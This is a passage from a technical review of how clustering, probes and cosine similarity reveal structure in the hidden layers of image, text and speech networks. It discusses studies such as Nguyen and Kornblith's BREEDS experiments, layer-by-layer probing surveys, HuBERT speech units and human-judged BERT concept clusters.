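Theory gives no obvious reason to expect more collapse in transformers than in convolutional networks. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that when training penalises large weights, the best solutions in both architectures are nearly collapsed, and that they approach full collapse as the number of blocks grows. Experiments in the paper with ResNets and vision transformers showed the same trend. The theorem applies to the training data and the best possible solution,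 which ordinary training may not reach.

### Training objectives

The loss function also affects how much of the finer structure the network retains. Nguyen and Kornblith compared the usual softmax cross-entropy with squared error in ResNet-50. On BREEDS, AMI was similar under the two losses for most of the network but dropped in the last layers under squared error.

This fits an earlier study, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which compared nine training objectives and found that the choice of objective mainly affected the last third of the network. Every objective that beat softmax on ImageNet also separated the classes more and reduced the variation within them, and the features were then less useful for other tasks. Softmax features gave the best results on most new data sets, both for linear probes and for nearest-neighbour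 classifiers, which label an image by the most similar training images.

Nguyen and Kornblith clustered four new data sets with the same trained models. Squared error again gave the worst results. Dropout, label smoothing (which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers) and sigmoid cross-entropy could all produce better clusters than softmax. Nguyen and Kornblith conclude that the features that transfer best to a linear probe do not necessarily form the best clusters.

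Their clearest example is Oxford-IIIT Pets, a data set of cat and dog breeds, but the alternatives already did better on it in the earlier study's own figures. The table shows accuracy on Pets and on a data set of car models.

| Objective | Pets, linear probe | Pets, nearest neighbours | Cars, linear probe | Cars, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.0% | 88.8% | 60.3% | 28.9% |
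| Label smoothing | 92.9% | 91.5% | 54.8% | 27.3% |
| Dropout | 92.6% | 91.1% | 54.7% | 27.8% |
| Sigmoid | 92.5% | 90.8% | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Squared error | 84.7% | 82.6% | 15.3% | 9.1% |

Softmax is therefore not the best choice on Pets by either clustering or classification. ImageNet contains 25 of the 37 breeds, so an objective that separates ImageNet's classes more strongly should help on Pets. Pets is weak evidence that probes and clustering can rank networks differently, though this may still be true in general.

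On new data, networks trained on subclass labels produced only slightly purer clusters than networks trained on superclass labels, except on Pets, where some breeds were also subclasses in the training data.

### Equal scores from different clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith trained each network three times with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights but not the data. The three runs of VGG-16 had almost the same AMI at every layer, so their clusters matched the subclasses about equally well. But the ARI between the clusters of different runs was low at most layers, which means the runs grouped the images differently. The same was true of ResNet-50.

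A small example shows how this can happen. Two networks each sort eight terriers and eight hounds into two clusters.

| Photographs | Cluster in run 1 | Cluster in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terriers 1–4 | A | A |
| Terriers 5–6 | A | B |
| Terriers 7–8 | B | A |
| Hounds 1–4 | B | B |
| Hounds 5–6 | B | A |
| Hounds 7–8 | A | B |

In both runs, cluster A contains six terriers and two hounds, and cluster B contains two terriers and six hounds. Both runs therefore have a purity of 0.75, an ARI of 0.20 and the same AMI when compared with the breeds. But they assign only half the photographs to the same cluster, and the ARI between them is −0.07, slightly worse than chance. Run 1 might have sorted the dogs by coat colour and run 2 by the photograph's background, if both are related to breed.

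Two clusterings that match the labels perfectly must also match each other, so this kind of disagreement can occur only when the match is imperfect. The clusters were indeed much more consistent across runs in the last layers of the networks trained on shuffled superclasses, where AMI was also high. But clusters can be consistent without matching the labels well. In VGG-16 trained on natural superclasses, they were most consistent at the first convolutional layer, where the embeddings are still close to the pixels and AMI is low.

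The seed result is a serious problem for an analyst without labels, because a group that disappears on retraining may have little to do with the data or the task. To check whether clusters are repeatable, the analyst has to compare the clusters themselves across several runs, since different clusters can produce the same AMI profile.

The networks may not be responsible for all of the disagreement. Ward clustering never undoes a merger, so a slight change in the distances can lead to different clusters. Measuring how much the clusters vary when the network stays the same is one way to separate the two causes. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) did this with embeddings of neurons from the visual cortex of mice. The researchers clustered one model's embeddings with a Gaussian mixture, which depends on random starting values, and varied only those values. The clusters became very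 unstable as their number grew. Agreement was even lower across three separately trained models clustered with the same starting values, so both the clustering method and the training contributed to the instability in this study.

*Context Staircase* (2026) gives a clearer reason for differences between seeds. Small networks trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds ended up with visibly different arrangements of token embeddings. Each arrangement matched one frequency component of the same pattern in the data, and the seed determined which component the network used. The differences therefore reflected structure in the data rather than random noise, but a plot from one seed would show only one of several possible arrangements.

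### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Nguyen and Kornblith also trained ViT-B, a vision transformer, on entity-13. Its highest AMI across all layers was lower than ResNet-50's on the natural and the shuffled data, and lower than VGG-16's on the shuffled data. They conclude that vision transformers are less clusterable than ResNets with similar performance, but ViT-B and ResNet-50 did not perform similarly. The next table gives each network's accuracy on the superclasses it was trained to recognise.

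| Network | Natural superclasses | Shuffled superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 86.6% | 78.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.3% | 72.6% |

ViT-B made more than twice as many errors as ResNet-50. Vision transformers usually need more training data than convolutional networks, and entity-13 has fewer than 70,000 training images. ViT-B's low AMI may therefore reflect a poorly trained network rather than a property of transformers.

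In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison by using ResNet-50 and ViT-B models that had all trained on the full ImageNet data set of over a million images. Some models had learned from labels and others without them, by self-supervision. The self-supervised methods MoCo-v3 and DINO, for instance, train a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image. They clustered the models' final embeddings of 26 data sets and averaged the AMI over several clustering methods. The table shows the results for ImageNet and for a data set of 555 kinds of bird.

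| Training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B | Birds, ResNet-50 | Birds, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MoCo-v3 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DINO | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

With DINO training, ViT-B had a higher AMI than ResNet-50 on 20 of the 26 data sets and a lower one on three. When both were trained with labels, ViT-B was higher on 13 and lower on nine. Lowe and colleagues suggest that DINO teaches a transformer to attend to the main object, which a ResNet cannot do because it has no attention. In line with this, when they pasted objects onto random backgrounds, DINO's ViT-B had an AMI of 0.61, compared with 0.43 for its ResNet-50. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, had already found that the transformer's advantage over ResNet-50 was much larger for nearest-neighbour classification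 than for linear probes.

These results contradict a general claim that vision transformers cluster worse, but Lowe and colleagues didn't repeat the BREEDS test. They examined only the final embeddings and clustered whole data sets instead of looking for hidden subclasses within a class. They also left out DINOv2, a later version of DINO, because its training data covered the same kinds of images as the test sets.

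More recent work on the DINO family also leaves the question open. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) compared five vision transformers by V-measure, a score from 0 to 1 for how well clusters match classes. DINOv3 averaged 0.817 and DINOv2 0.769, while three models trained on images with text scored between 0.597 and 0.652. Training can therefore make a large difference in transformers, but the study included no convolutional network. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that classification improves smoothly with depth in its largest model, but it used a trained linear layer as the classifier. In ResNet-50, classification of this kind also improved smoothly with depth, while clustering results were uneven.

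*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that a small set of high-variance directions dominates the similarities between image patches in DINOv2 and DINOv3. When the researchers scaled these directions down to the variance of the others, a DINOv3 model still classified ImageNet photographs just as accurately, both with a linear probe and with nearest neighbours. Clusters of patches in these models may therefore reflect directions that contribute little to recognising objects. The unchanged nearest-neighbour accuracy suggests that clusters of whole images are less affected.

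No published study appears to have compared DINOv2 or DINOv3 with a similar convolutional network on the BREEDS test. *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?* (2023) built 12 more data sets from BREEDS that such a study could use, and scored Ward clusters by AMI and purity in the same way. Self-supervised networks are trained without the superclass labels, so nothing in their training rewards merging the subclasses. A fair test would therefore need a convolutional network trained with the same self-supervised method on the same images.

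## Surveys of pretrained models layer by layer

Most analysts study models that somebody else trained, so they can choose which layer to read but cannot vary the labels or the seed. Several recent surveys test the choice of layer by training a probe on every layer of many models and plotting its accuracy against depth. The resulting depth profile shows where a property is decodable, but the clearest clusters may be in other layers, as they were in some image networks.

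### How the readout moves the peak

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 text models with 66 to 581 million parameters on 13 data sets. The tasks were classifying single texts, classifying sentence pairs, rating sentence similarity and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model, data set, readout and probe, they recorded which third of the network contained the best layer.

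| Readout | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Last token | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| CLS | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |

Batra and colleagues used mean pooling only for classifying single texts but CLS for all four kinds of task, so the table mixes the effect of the readout with that of the task. The contrast remains in single-text classification alone, where the first third of the network contained a layer within one percentage point of the best in 83.2% of cases with mean pooling and 20.6% with CLS. The mean-pooling figure includes 36 cases without a matching CLS result. Even if all 36 had such a layer, at least 83 of the other 107 (78%) did too.

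The CLS token starts with the same vector for every text, so it contains nothing about the text until attention copies content into it. The average over tokens includes information about every word from the start, which is often enough to identify a topic or sentiment. An analyst might therefore conclude that topic information appears late in a model when using the CLS token, but early in the same model when using the average.

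The position of the peak is also a poor guide to which readout to use. Batra and colleagues compared mean pooling and CLS, each at its best layer, and mean pooling did better in 96.3% of the 107 matched cases, by 8.3 percentage points on average.

The effect of the readout is clearest in a group of encoder-decoder models trained to produce sentence embeddings. On single-text classification, their median best layer was at 8% of the network's depth with mean pooling and 83% with the last token. The task also affects which layers do best. In models trained to fill in masked words, the first third of the network contained a near-best layer in 60.4% of cases for single-text classification but only 3.1% for sentence similarity.

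When a profile is nearly flat, noise can determine where it peaks. On multiple-choice questions, the best layers were spread almost evenly over the three thirds of the network, as we would expect if they were random. With the CLS readout, models that generate text always had an early layer within one point of the best. CLS usually means the first position, which can't attend to the rest of the text under a causal mask. If Batra and colleagues read that position, the profile may be flat because the readout contains almost no relevant information at any layer.

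### Profiles in larger models

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested nine language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They averaged the token vectors, excluding start markers and other special tokens, and trained linear probes on 24 classification tasks covering 31 languages. The probes performed best around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the others. They cite Skean and colleagues' 2025 paper *Layer by Layer*, which similarly found that intermediate layers of language models can outperform the last one on a range of tasks.

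This differs from the early peaks that Batra and colleagues found with mean pooling, although both studies trained probes to classify texts. The larger models differed from most of the smaller ones in architecture and training objective, and the tasks were multilingual. Neither survey varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Odonnat and colleagues also compared eight reading points inside each block. Moving from the end of the network to the residual stream at 60% depth raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on average, while reading the vectors after the second normalisation step at the same depth raised it by 2.4 points. The reading point within a block therefore mattered more than this change of depth.

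The probes may have improved because normalisation rescales each token's vector separately before the analyst averages them, which stops a few very long vectors from dominating the average. The learned gain in the normalisation step is an unlikely explanation, because a linear probe can largely compensate for a scale that is the same for every input.

In 15 image models, the best place to read from was most often in the last layer, usually at the hidden activations of its MLP. These generally have more dimensions than the residual stream, which gives a linear probe more inputs. Earlier studies of image models had differing results. According to Odonnat and colleagues, Skean and colleagues found that the last layer was best in DINOv2, while a 2025 study of contrastively trained models found the best embeddings in intermediate layers.

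The similarity between the training data and the test data may explain part of this disagreement. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. In another experiment, middle layers were best on data very unlike the model's training data, but after fine-tuning on the new data, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. A peak in the middle can therefore reflect a mismatch between the model and the task rather than a function that middle layers always have.

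### Models that mix attention with other mechanisms

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, compared a small transformer with six hybrids. The hybrids alternated full-attention layers with layers that need less compute. For the latter, three hybrids used sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a fixed number of recent tokens. The other three used recurrent layers, which compress the past into a running state: Lightning (a form of linear attention), Mamba-2 (a state-space layer) and Gated DeltaNet.

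The researchers inserted a "needle", a piece of information to be retrieved, into a long text and trained a probe to identify it from the last token of the question. In the hybrids, the probe's accuracy rose almost entirely at full-attention layers in the middle of the network, while in the ordinary transformer it rose continuously over the middle layers.

An intervention by Qiao and colleagues supported the probe results. Limiting the full-attention layers of trained hybrids to about 2,048 tokens made predictions on long texts much worse, while limiting the other layers in the same way made little difference. The needle was present at its own position in the text from the first layer, so the profile shows when attention moved it to the question.

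The next table compares the best layers in the two broader surveys.

| Study | Models | Readout and task | Where the best layer usually lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues | Small text models | Mean pooling, classifying single texts | First third |
| Batra and colleagues | Small text models | CLS, four kinds of task | Last third |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters | Mean pooling, classifying texts | 50–70% of the depth |
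| Odonnat and colleagues | Image models | Average over patches, classifying images | Last layer |

Both surveys found that the last layer of a language model is often not the best one to read. The CLS results and the needle experiment suggest that a single token's representation often encodes a property from elsewhere in the text only after several layers. The surveys do not support a single best depth for all models and tasks.

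### Choosing a layer without labels

An analyst without labels cannot train probes to find the best layer. Batra and colleagues therefore tested whether the geometry of the embeddings could identify it, using 383 combinations of encoder, data set, readout and probe that covered 12 encoders and 8 data sets. The table shows how often each rule for choosing a layer picked one of the three best, and how much better or worse the chosen layer scored than the encoder's last layer.

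| Rule | One of the three best layers | Change from the last layer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the last layer | 38.9% | 0 |
| Lowest anisotropy | 39.4% | −0.88 |
| IsoScore | 35.2% | −2.07 |
| Highest effective rank | 42.8% | +0.45 |
| Combined index | 51.7% | +1.20 |
| Best layer according to the labels | 100% | +3.00 |

Choosing the least anisotropic layer found a top-three layer slightly more often than always taking the last one, but it picked worse layers when it missed. This poor result makes sense because a shared offset raises anisotropy without hindering a linear probe.

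Effective rank did better. It measures how evenly the embeddings spread over their directions:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is direction i's share of the sum of singular values, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each direction. If ten directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is 10. A higher effective rank means more directions are large enough for a probe to use easily, but those directions may not separate the classes of interest.

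Batra and colleagues' index combines effective rank with several other measures. It scores layers higher when their singular values depart from a simple power law, their smallest directions are not too small compared with the largest, and their embeddings spread in many directions locally. It also includes a fixed term that depends only on a layer's depth, not on its embeddings. This term is proportional to d⁴(1 − d), where d runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end, so it is largest at 80% of the depth.

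Without the depth preference, the index's gain fell from 1.20 points to 0.73, so almost 40% of the improvement depended on that preference. Always taking the layer at 80% depth would be a useful control, but the main comparison does not include it. Batra and colleagues also compared variants of the index on the same 383 combinations they used to report its success, so the chosen version may look better than it would on new data.

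The index also suited some tasks better than others. On single-text classification, the best layer's index was on average 0.70 higher than the last layer's. On sentence similarity, it was 0.41 lower, so a higher index tended to indicate the wrong layer.

Evidence for larger models is limited. The index improved on the last layer in each of four additional models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, but the test covered only 57 combinations. The main study tested decoder-only models only on multiple-choice questions, where the gain was 0.11 points.

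### Cosine similarity between adjacent layers

Researchers also compare a token's vectors before and after a layer, and may conclude that the layer is redundant if their cosine similarity is close to 1. But a residual connection adds the layer's output to the existing vector, so the similarity is likely to be high even if the output matters.

Suppose a layer adds an update u that is perpendicular to the existing vector x. Then

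cos(x, x + u) = 1/√(1 + ‖u‖²/‖x‖²)

Suppose a layer adds an update of length 10, orthogonal to the residual stream vector x. The cosine similarity between x and the updated vector is 0.995 if x has length 100 and 0.89 if x has length 20. An update of the same size therefore changes the cosine similarity much less when the residual stream vector is longer.

Cosine similarity between a layer's input and output can make later layers look redundant even when every layer contributes equally. If each layer adds an update of length 10 that is perpendicular to everything before it, and we ignore the initial vector, the residual stream has length 10√n after n layers. The cosine between the next layer's input and output is then √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.71 after one layer, 0.953 after ten and 0.984 after thirty. With a threshold of 0.95, every layer from the eleventh onwards would count as redundant.

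A large constant component has a similar effect. Suppose a vector consists of a constant part of length 100 and a perpendicular part of length 20 that depends on the input. If a layer replaces the second part with a new one of the same length, perpendicular to both original parts, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 10,000/10,400, or 0.96, although none of the original input-specific part remains. Subtracting each layer's average embedding first would remove the constant part and reveal the change.

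In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) studied the last token of reasoning problems in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They proposed that early layers turn language into concepts, middle layers reason, and late layers turn the result back into language. They counted middle layers as "idle" if the cosine similarity between adjacent layers exceeded 0.95, which in one of their plots applied to layers 23 to 28.

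The evidence for three stages is stronger than the evidence for idle layers. Translations of the same question became more similar towards the middle layers and less similar near the end, while different questions in the same language showed the opposite pattern. A change in a shared offset cannot easily explain this result, because it would tend to move both similarities in the same direction. The claim about idle layers relies only on the size of the cosine, and a perpendicular update a third as long as the residual stream would still give a cosine of 0.95.

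### Idle layers, averaging and correction

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, also found that most middle layers change a token's direction only slightly, but they interpret this differently. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned a token's vector by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made small, fairly even turns, which the researchers approximate as 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer, a cosine of 0.90. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the vector less.

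Liu and colleagues suggest that many layers make similar but imperfect estimates of the same overall change, and that adding these estimates cancels part of the error. If each of n layers supplies 1/n of the change with an independent error, the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, grows roughly with the square of this error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should shrink in proportion to 1/n.

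Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 language models. They found that the part of the loss that depends on depth is approximately inversely proportional to depth to the power of 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3, which is close to the predicted power of 1. In their toy networks, layers that carried out successive steps of a smooth process gave a power of 3 once training had converged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern as in the language models. But if their explanation is right, a layer can resemble its neighbours and still improve the model.

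They also report that middle layers barely change the vectors' length, so growth of the residual stream cannot explain every high cosine between adjacent layers. At constant length, turning a vector by 26 degrees requires an update 45% as long as the vector. Other measurements suggest that growth matters in some models. Schulte and Rügamer, for example, found that last-token vectors move apart mainly because they lengthen. Cosine ignores length, so a high value can mean either a small update or a larger one that mainly changes the vector's length. Reporting the length of each update relative to the vector it changes would distinguish the two.

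Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that layers make. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Updates of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's opposing update changed in response, so the opposition is not just two fixed directions that happen to conflict.

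Comparing the whole residual stream vector before and after each layer can hide that one layer partly cancels the previous layer's update. Suppose the stream has length 100 and one layer adds a perpendicular update of length 10. The next layer's update also has length 10 and is perpendicular to the original stream, but its cosine with the first update is −0.2. It therefore cancels a fifth of the first update and adds 9.8 units in another direction. The cosine between the vectors before and after each layer is still above 0.99.

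These corrections show that high similarity between adjacent vectors can occur alongside active, learned processing. They were absent early in the training of the OLMo models and became stronger as training continued. They do not refute Shao and colleagues' claim that layers 23 to 28 are idle, because Patrawala and colleagues found the corrections mainly in the first two-thirds of the networks, and those layers come later.

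Corrections also affect how to interpret a cluster at a single layer, because the next layer may partly remove the feature that produced it. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, corrections were most frequent at numbers, dates, punctuation and line breaks. Line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Last-token readouts often use punctuation or line breaks, so analysts should check whether the clusters persist in neighbouring layers.

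### What pruning can establish

Deleting a layer (pruning) tests redundancy more directly than cosine similarity does. Shao and colleagues cite pruning studies by Gromov and colleagues and by Men and colleagues as evidence that later middle layers affect performance less than earlier ones. They also cite experiments in which deleting or swapping middle layers hurt performance much less than changing the first or last layers. These results support the view that some layers are dispensable, at least for the tasks tested.

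A small effect from deleting one layer does not show that the layer does nothing, because it could also mean that the layer makes a small contribution. If the depth-related part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers, going from 32 layers to 31 increases it by only about 3%, while going to 24 increases it by a third. These figures compare networks trained at each depth, and deleting layers without retraining could do more damage. Deleting several layers together is more informative, since idle layers could all be removed without much harm. Patrawala and colleagues also cite evidence that later components can compensate when researchers disable earlier ones, so pruning may underestimate what a layer normally contributes.

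Batra and colleagues' index selected a layer in the first fifth of the encoder in 84 of the 383 combinations they tested. Probes on these layers scored 2.3 points higher on average than probes on the last layer. An analyst could therefore discard most of the network for those classification and similarity tasks, but the discarded layers may still be essential for predicting words.

### Reading a state-space model

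State-space models offer another choice of readout. At each token t, a layer of Mamba updates its running state h from the current input u:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The output y_t then passes through a gate and a further projection. An analyst can use the final state, which has received content from every token, or average the outputs. *Lost in State Space* reports an average cosine of 0.45 for averaged outputs and 0.9999 for final states, but the 0.45 comes from only ten sentences. On 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a data set with human ratings of similarity, averaged outputs had an average cosine of 0.9966, almost as high as the 0.9992 for final states. The paper does not explain the difference between 0.45 and 0.9966, so 0.45 is not a reliable estimate for averaged outputs in general.

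The study also tested Mamba-130M's outputs at the ends of 32-token segments by training small nonlinear probes to identify sentiment and judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable.

| Readout | Average cosine on STS-B | Rank correlation with human similarity ratings | Sentiment accuracy | Acceptability score (0 = no better than guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 0.9992 | 0.281 | 79.0% | 0.000 |
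| Average of outputs | 0.9966 | 0.236 | 84.4% | 0.253 |
| Outputs at segment ends | 0.9999 | 0.316 | 80.5% | 0.246 |

The readout with the highest average cosine agreed best with the human ratings. Noise is an implausible explanation for these correlations, although *Lost in State Space* attributes them to it. With 1,500 unrelated pairs of values, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.026, so a correlation of 0.316 is roughly 12 standard errors above zero. The agreement is weak, but tiny differences between nearly parallel vectors still contain information about meaning. RoBERTa's mean-pooled embeddings reached a correlation of 0.650 with an average cosine of 0.984.

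The acceptability probe on the final states gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. The researchers attribute this to effectively constant input. But a probe on the same kind of state identified sentiment with 79% accuracy in a single run, so those states must contain differences that a probe can use. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9999 differ by about 1.4% of their length, and a probe may struggle to learn from so small a difference without rescaling. The probes began with LayerNorm, which does not remove an offset shared by all inputs. Standardising each coordinate over the data set before training would test whether the final states lack information about acceptability or the probe failed to find it.

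## Checks against trained probes, human labels and interventions

Speech is useful for testing whether clusters in hidden layers correspond to real categories. Phoneticians have long divided speech into phones (individual speech sounds), and software can align a transcript with a recording to label each short slice, or frame, with its phone. Researchers can then compare the clusters with these labels, which the network was not trained on.

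### Speech units

*HuBERT* (2021) introduced a speech model of the same name that learns from k-means clusters. The researchers ran k-means on MFCCs, standard acoustic features with 39 numbers per frame. They then hid parts of each recording and trained a transformer to predict which clusters the hidden frames belonged to. Finally, they clustered the outputs of this model's sixth layer and trained a second model to predict the new clusters.

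The researchers measured how well the clusters matched phones by phone-normalised mutual information:

PNMI = (H(phone) − H(phone | cluster)) / H(phone)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so PNMI is the fraction by which knowing a frame's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its phone. The next table compares several sets of training targets. The last column gives the word error rate of a speech recogniser built on a model trained with each set.

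| Source of the targets | Number of targets | PNMI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on MFCCs | 100 | 0.243 | 17.86% |
| k-means on MFCCs | 500 | 0.276 | 18.40% |
| k-means on layer 6 of the first model | 500 | 0.637 | 11.91% |
| k-means on layer 9 of the second model | 500 | 0.704 | 10.75% |
| A supervised speech recogniser | 8,976 | 0.809 | 10.38% |

Clustering embeddings from the first model's sixth layer gave more than twice the PNMI of clustering acoustic features, even though that model had learned only from crude acoustic clusters. Both cases used 500 clusters, so the improvement came from the embeddings, which separated phones better. The last k-means targets were also nearly as useful for training as the supervised ones.

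When the researchers repeated k-means ten times, the standard deviation of PNMI was at most 0.012. The score was stable, but the runs may still have grouped different frames together. Nguyen and Kornblith's image networks had almost identical scores across seeds even though their clusters differed.

The best layer depended on the training targets. In the first model, clusters matched phones best around the sixth layer and much worse in the last few. *HuBERT* suggests that those last layers had learned to imitate the poor acoustic clusters used as targets. In the second model, which had better targets, the match generally improved with depth.

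The number of clusters also affects the scores. As clusters get smaller, phone purity (purity with phones as the classes) tends to rise and cluster purity (the share of a phone's frames that fall in its most common cluster) tends to fall. In *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders* (2026), going from 500 to 10,000 clusters raised phone purity for Tamil from 0.303 to 0.474 and lowered cluster purity from 0.140 to 0.055. Despite the drop in cluster purity, the extra clusters made the system's generated speech easier to recognise.

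Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026) tested in *DiscoPhon* whether such clusters also correspond to phones in unfamiliar languages. They trained versions of HuBERT on recordings that excluded all the test languages, then used k-means to sort speech in Basque, English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Wolof into 256 units. On average, knowing the unit removed 49–58% of the uncertainty about which phone was spoken. The higher values came after further training on ten hours of unlabelled speech in each language.

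The units did much worse when used as a transcription. Poli and colleagues replaced each unit with its most common phone, then divided the number of inserted, missing and wrong phones by the number of true phones. For the HuBERT models, this phone error rate was between 98% and 127%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. If one "a" lasts ten frames and the fifth is labelled "e", 90% of the frames are correct, but the transcription reads "a e a" and contains two insertions for one true phone. For a related model, SpidR, insertions made up 58–69% of the errors.

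k-means allows this flickering because it assigns each frame without considering its neighbours. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) used a hidden Markov model, which takes the order of the frames into account. On HuBERT's embeddings, this raised phone purity by four percentage points over k-means. Even with the k-means centres unchanged, forcing the assignments to form longer segments improved the match with phones.

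When Poli and colleagues set the number of k-means units to the true number of phonemes plus one for silence, and required each unit to stand for a different phoneme, the error rate rose to between 179% and 265%. They attribute this to the strict matching, since several units naturally correspond to a frequent sound, while rare sounds have few or none. But their comparison also reduced the number of units, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (2025) likewise found that several k-means clusters often mapped to one phone in another speech model, WavLM. Clusters in speech models are therefore informative about phones, but counting them would not reveal how many phonemes a language has.

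### Word clusters judged by people

Researchers often have no complete list of the categories a language model might use. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, therefore asked people to judge clusters of BERT's embeddings. The team took about 210,000 words in context from news sentences, leaving out function words and any word that occurred only once or more than ten times. They sorted the final-layer embeddings into 1,000 clusters by Ward clustering, the method Nguyen and Kornblith used.

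Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Some clusters were finer than ordinary grammatical categories. For example, BERT's embeddings separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money. Other clusters reflected stereotypes, such as one that grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with words for female relatives.

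The 87.1% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Dalvi and colleagues counted any linguistic relation between the words in a cluster as meaningful, including a shared ending or capital letter, and a person who looks for such a relation may well find one. The annotators also judged only the final layer, so the study does not show whether they would have found fewer meaningful clusters in an earlier layer or an untrained network.

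Dalvi and colleagues used automatic labels instead of human ones to study how clusters change with depth. They counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category. Clusters based on shared letter sequences were most common in the embedding layer, before the first block, and became rarer with depth. Clusters that matched parts of speech and other grammatical categories were most common in the middle and higher layers. Clusters that matched WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, were most common in the embedding layer and declined after the middle. The human judgements may therefore reflect word meanings already in the input vectors as much as anything the later layers added.

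Clusters of words that begin a sentence appeared only in the last layers. This surprised Dalvi and colleagues, because the embedding layer explicitly includes each word's position. But position can be decodable from that layer without being prominent enough to form clusters, so when the clusters appear does not show when the network first had the information.

The share of clusters that match also depends on the categories. In the final layer, 30% of the clusters matched a detailed part-of-speech tag, and 50% matched when the researchers merged the tags into nine broad ones. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 87% of last-layer clusters in BERT matched a part-of-speech tag. Differences in the tags, data or model training could explain the gap, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

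### How the algorithm shapes the clusters

Ordinary language contains a few very frequent words and many rare ones, which makes it hard to cluster correctly with k-means. Suppose 1,000 recordings of a frequent word lie evenly spaced between 0 and 10 on a line, and 10 recordings of a rare word all lie at 20. With k = 2, the correct split gives a value of about 8,300 for J, the quantity that k-means minimises. Cutting the frequent word in half and grouping the rare word with the upper half gives about 3,600. Minimising J therefore splits the frequent word, despite the wide gap between the two words.

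*Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found this tendency in clusters of spoken words, where k-means produced clusters of similar size. Agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest clusters, and a graph-based method recovered the real words better in all three languages tested. These two methods gave similar results, so the paper attributes the improvement to dropping the assumption that clusters form around centres.

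*To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) similarly states that k-means assumes round clusters of equal size, while agglomerative clustering assumes nothing about their shape. Whether agglomerative clustering assumes a shape depends on its rule for merging clusters. Ward clustering merges the pair that increases J least, so in the example it would also join the rare word to half of the frequent one. A rule that merges the clusters with the smallest gap between them would keep the two words apart.

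Dalvi and colleagues found that assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest centre, as k-means does, was inaccurate because their clusters had irregular shapes. A trained classifier worked better. They also tried to choose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, but the results were unreliable.

Agglomerative clustering takes a lot of memory. The Ward method needed about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 embeddings. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) proposes a less demanding alternative and shows an example in which it finds a specific concept about oil prices and economic data, while k-means returns a broader economic cluster. One example chosen by the method's developers is weak evidence that it works better in general.

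### Plots compared with classifiers

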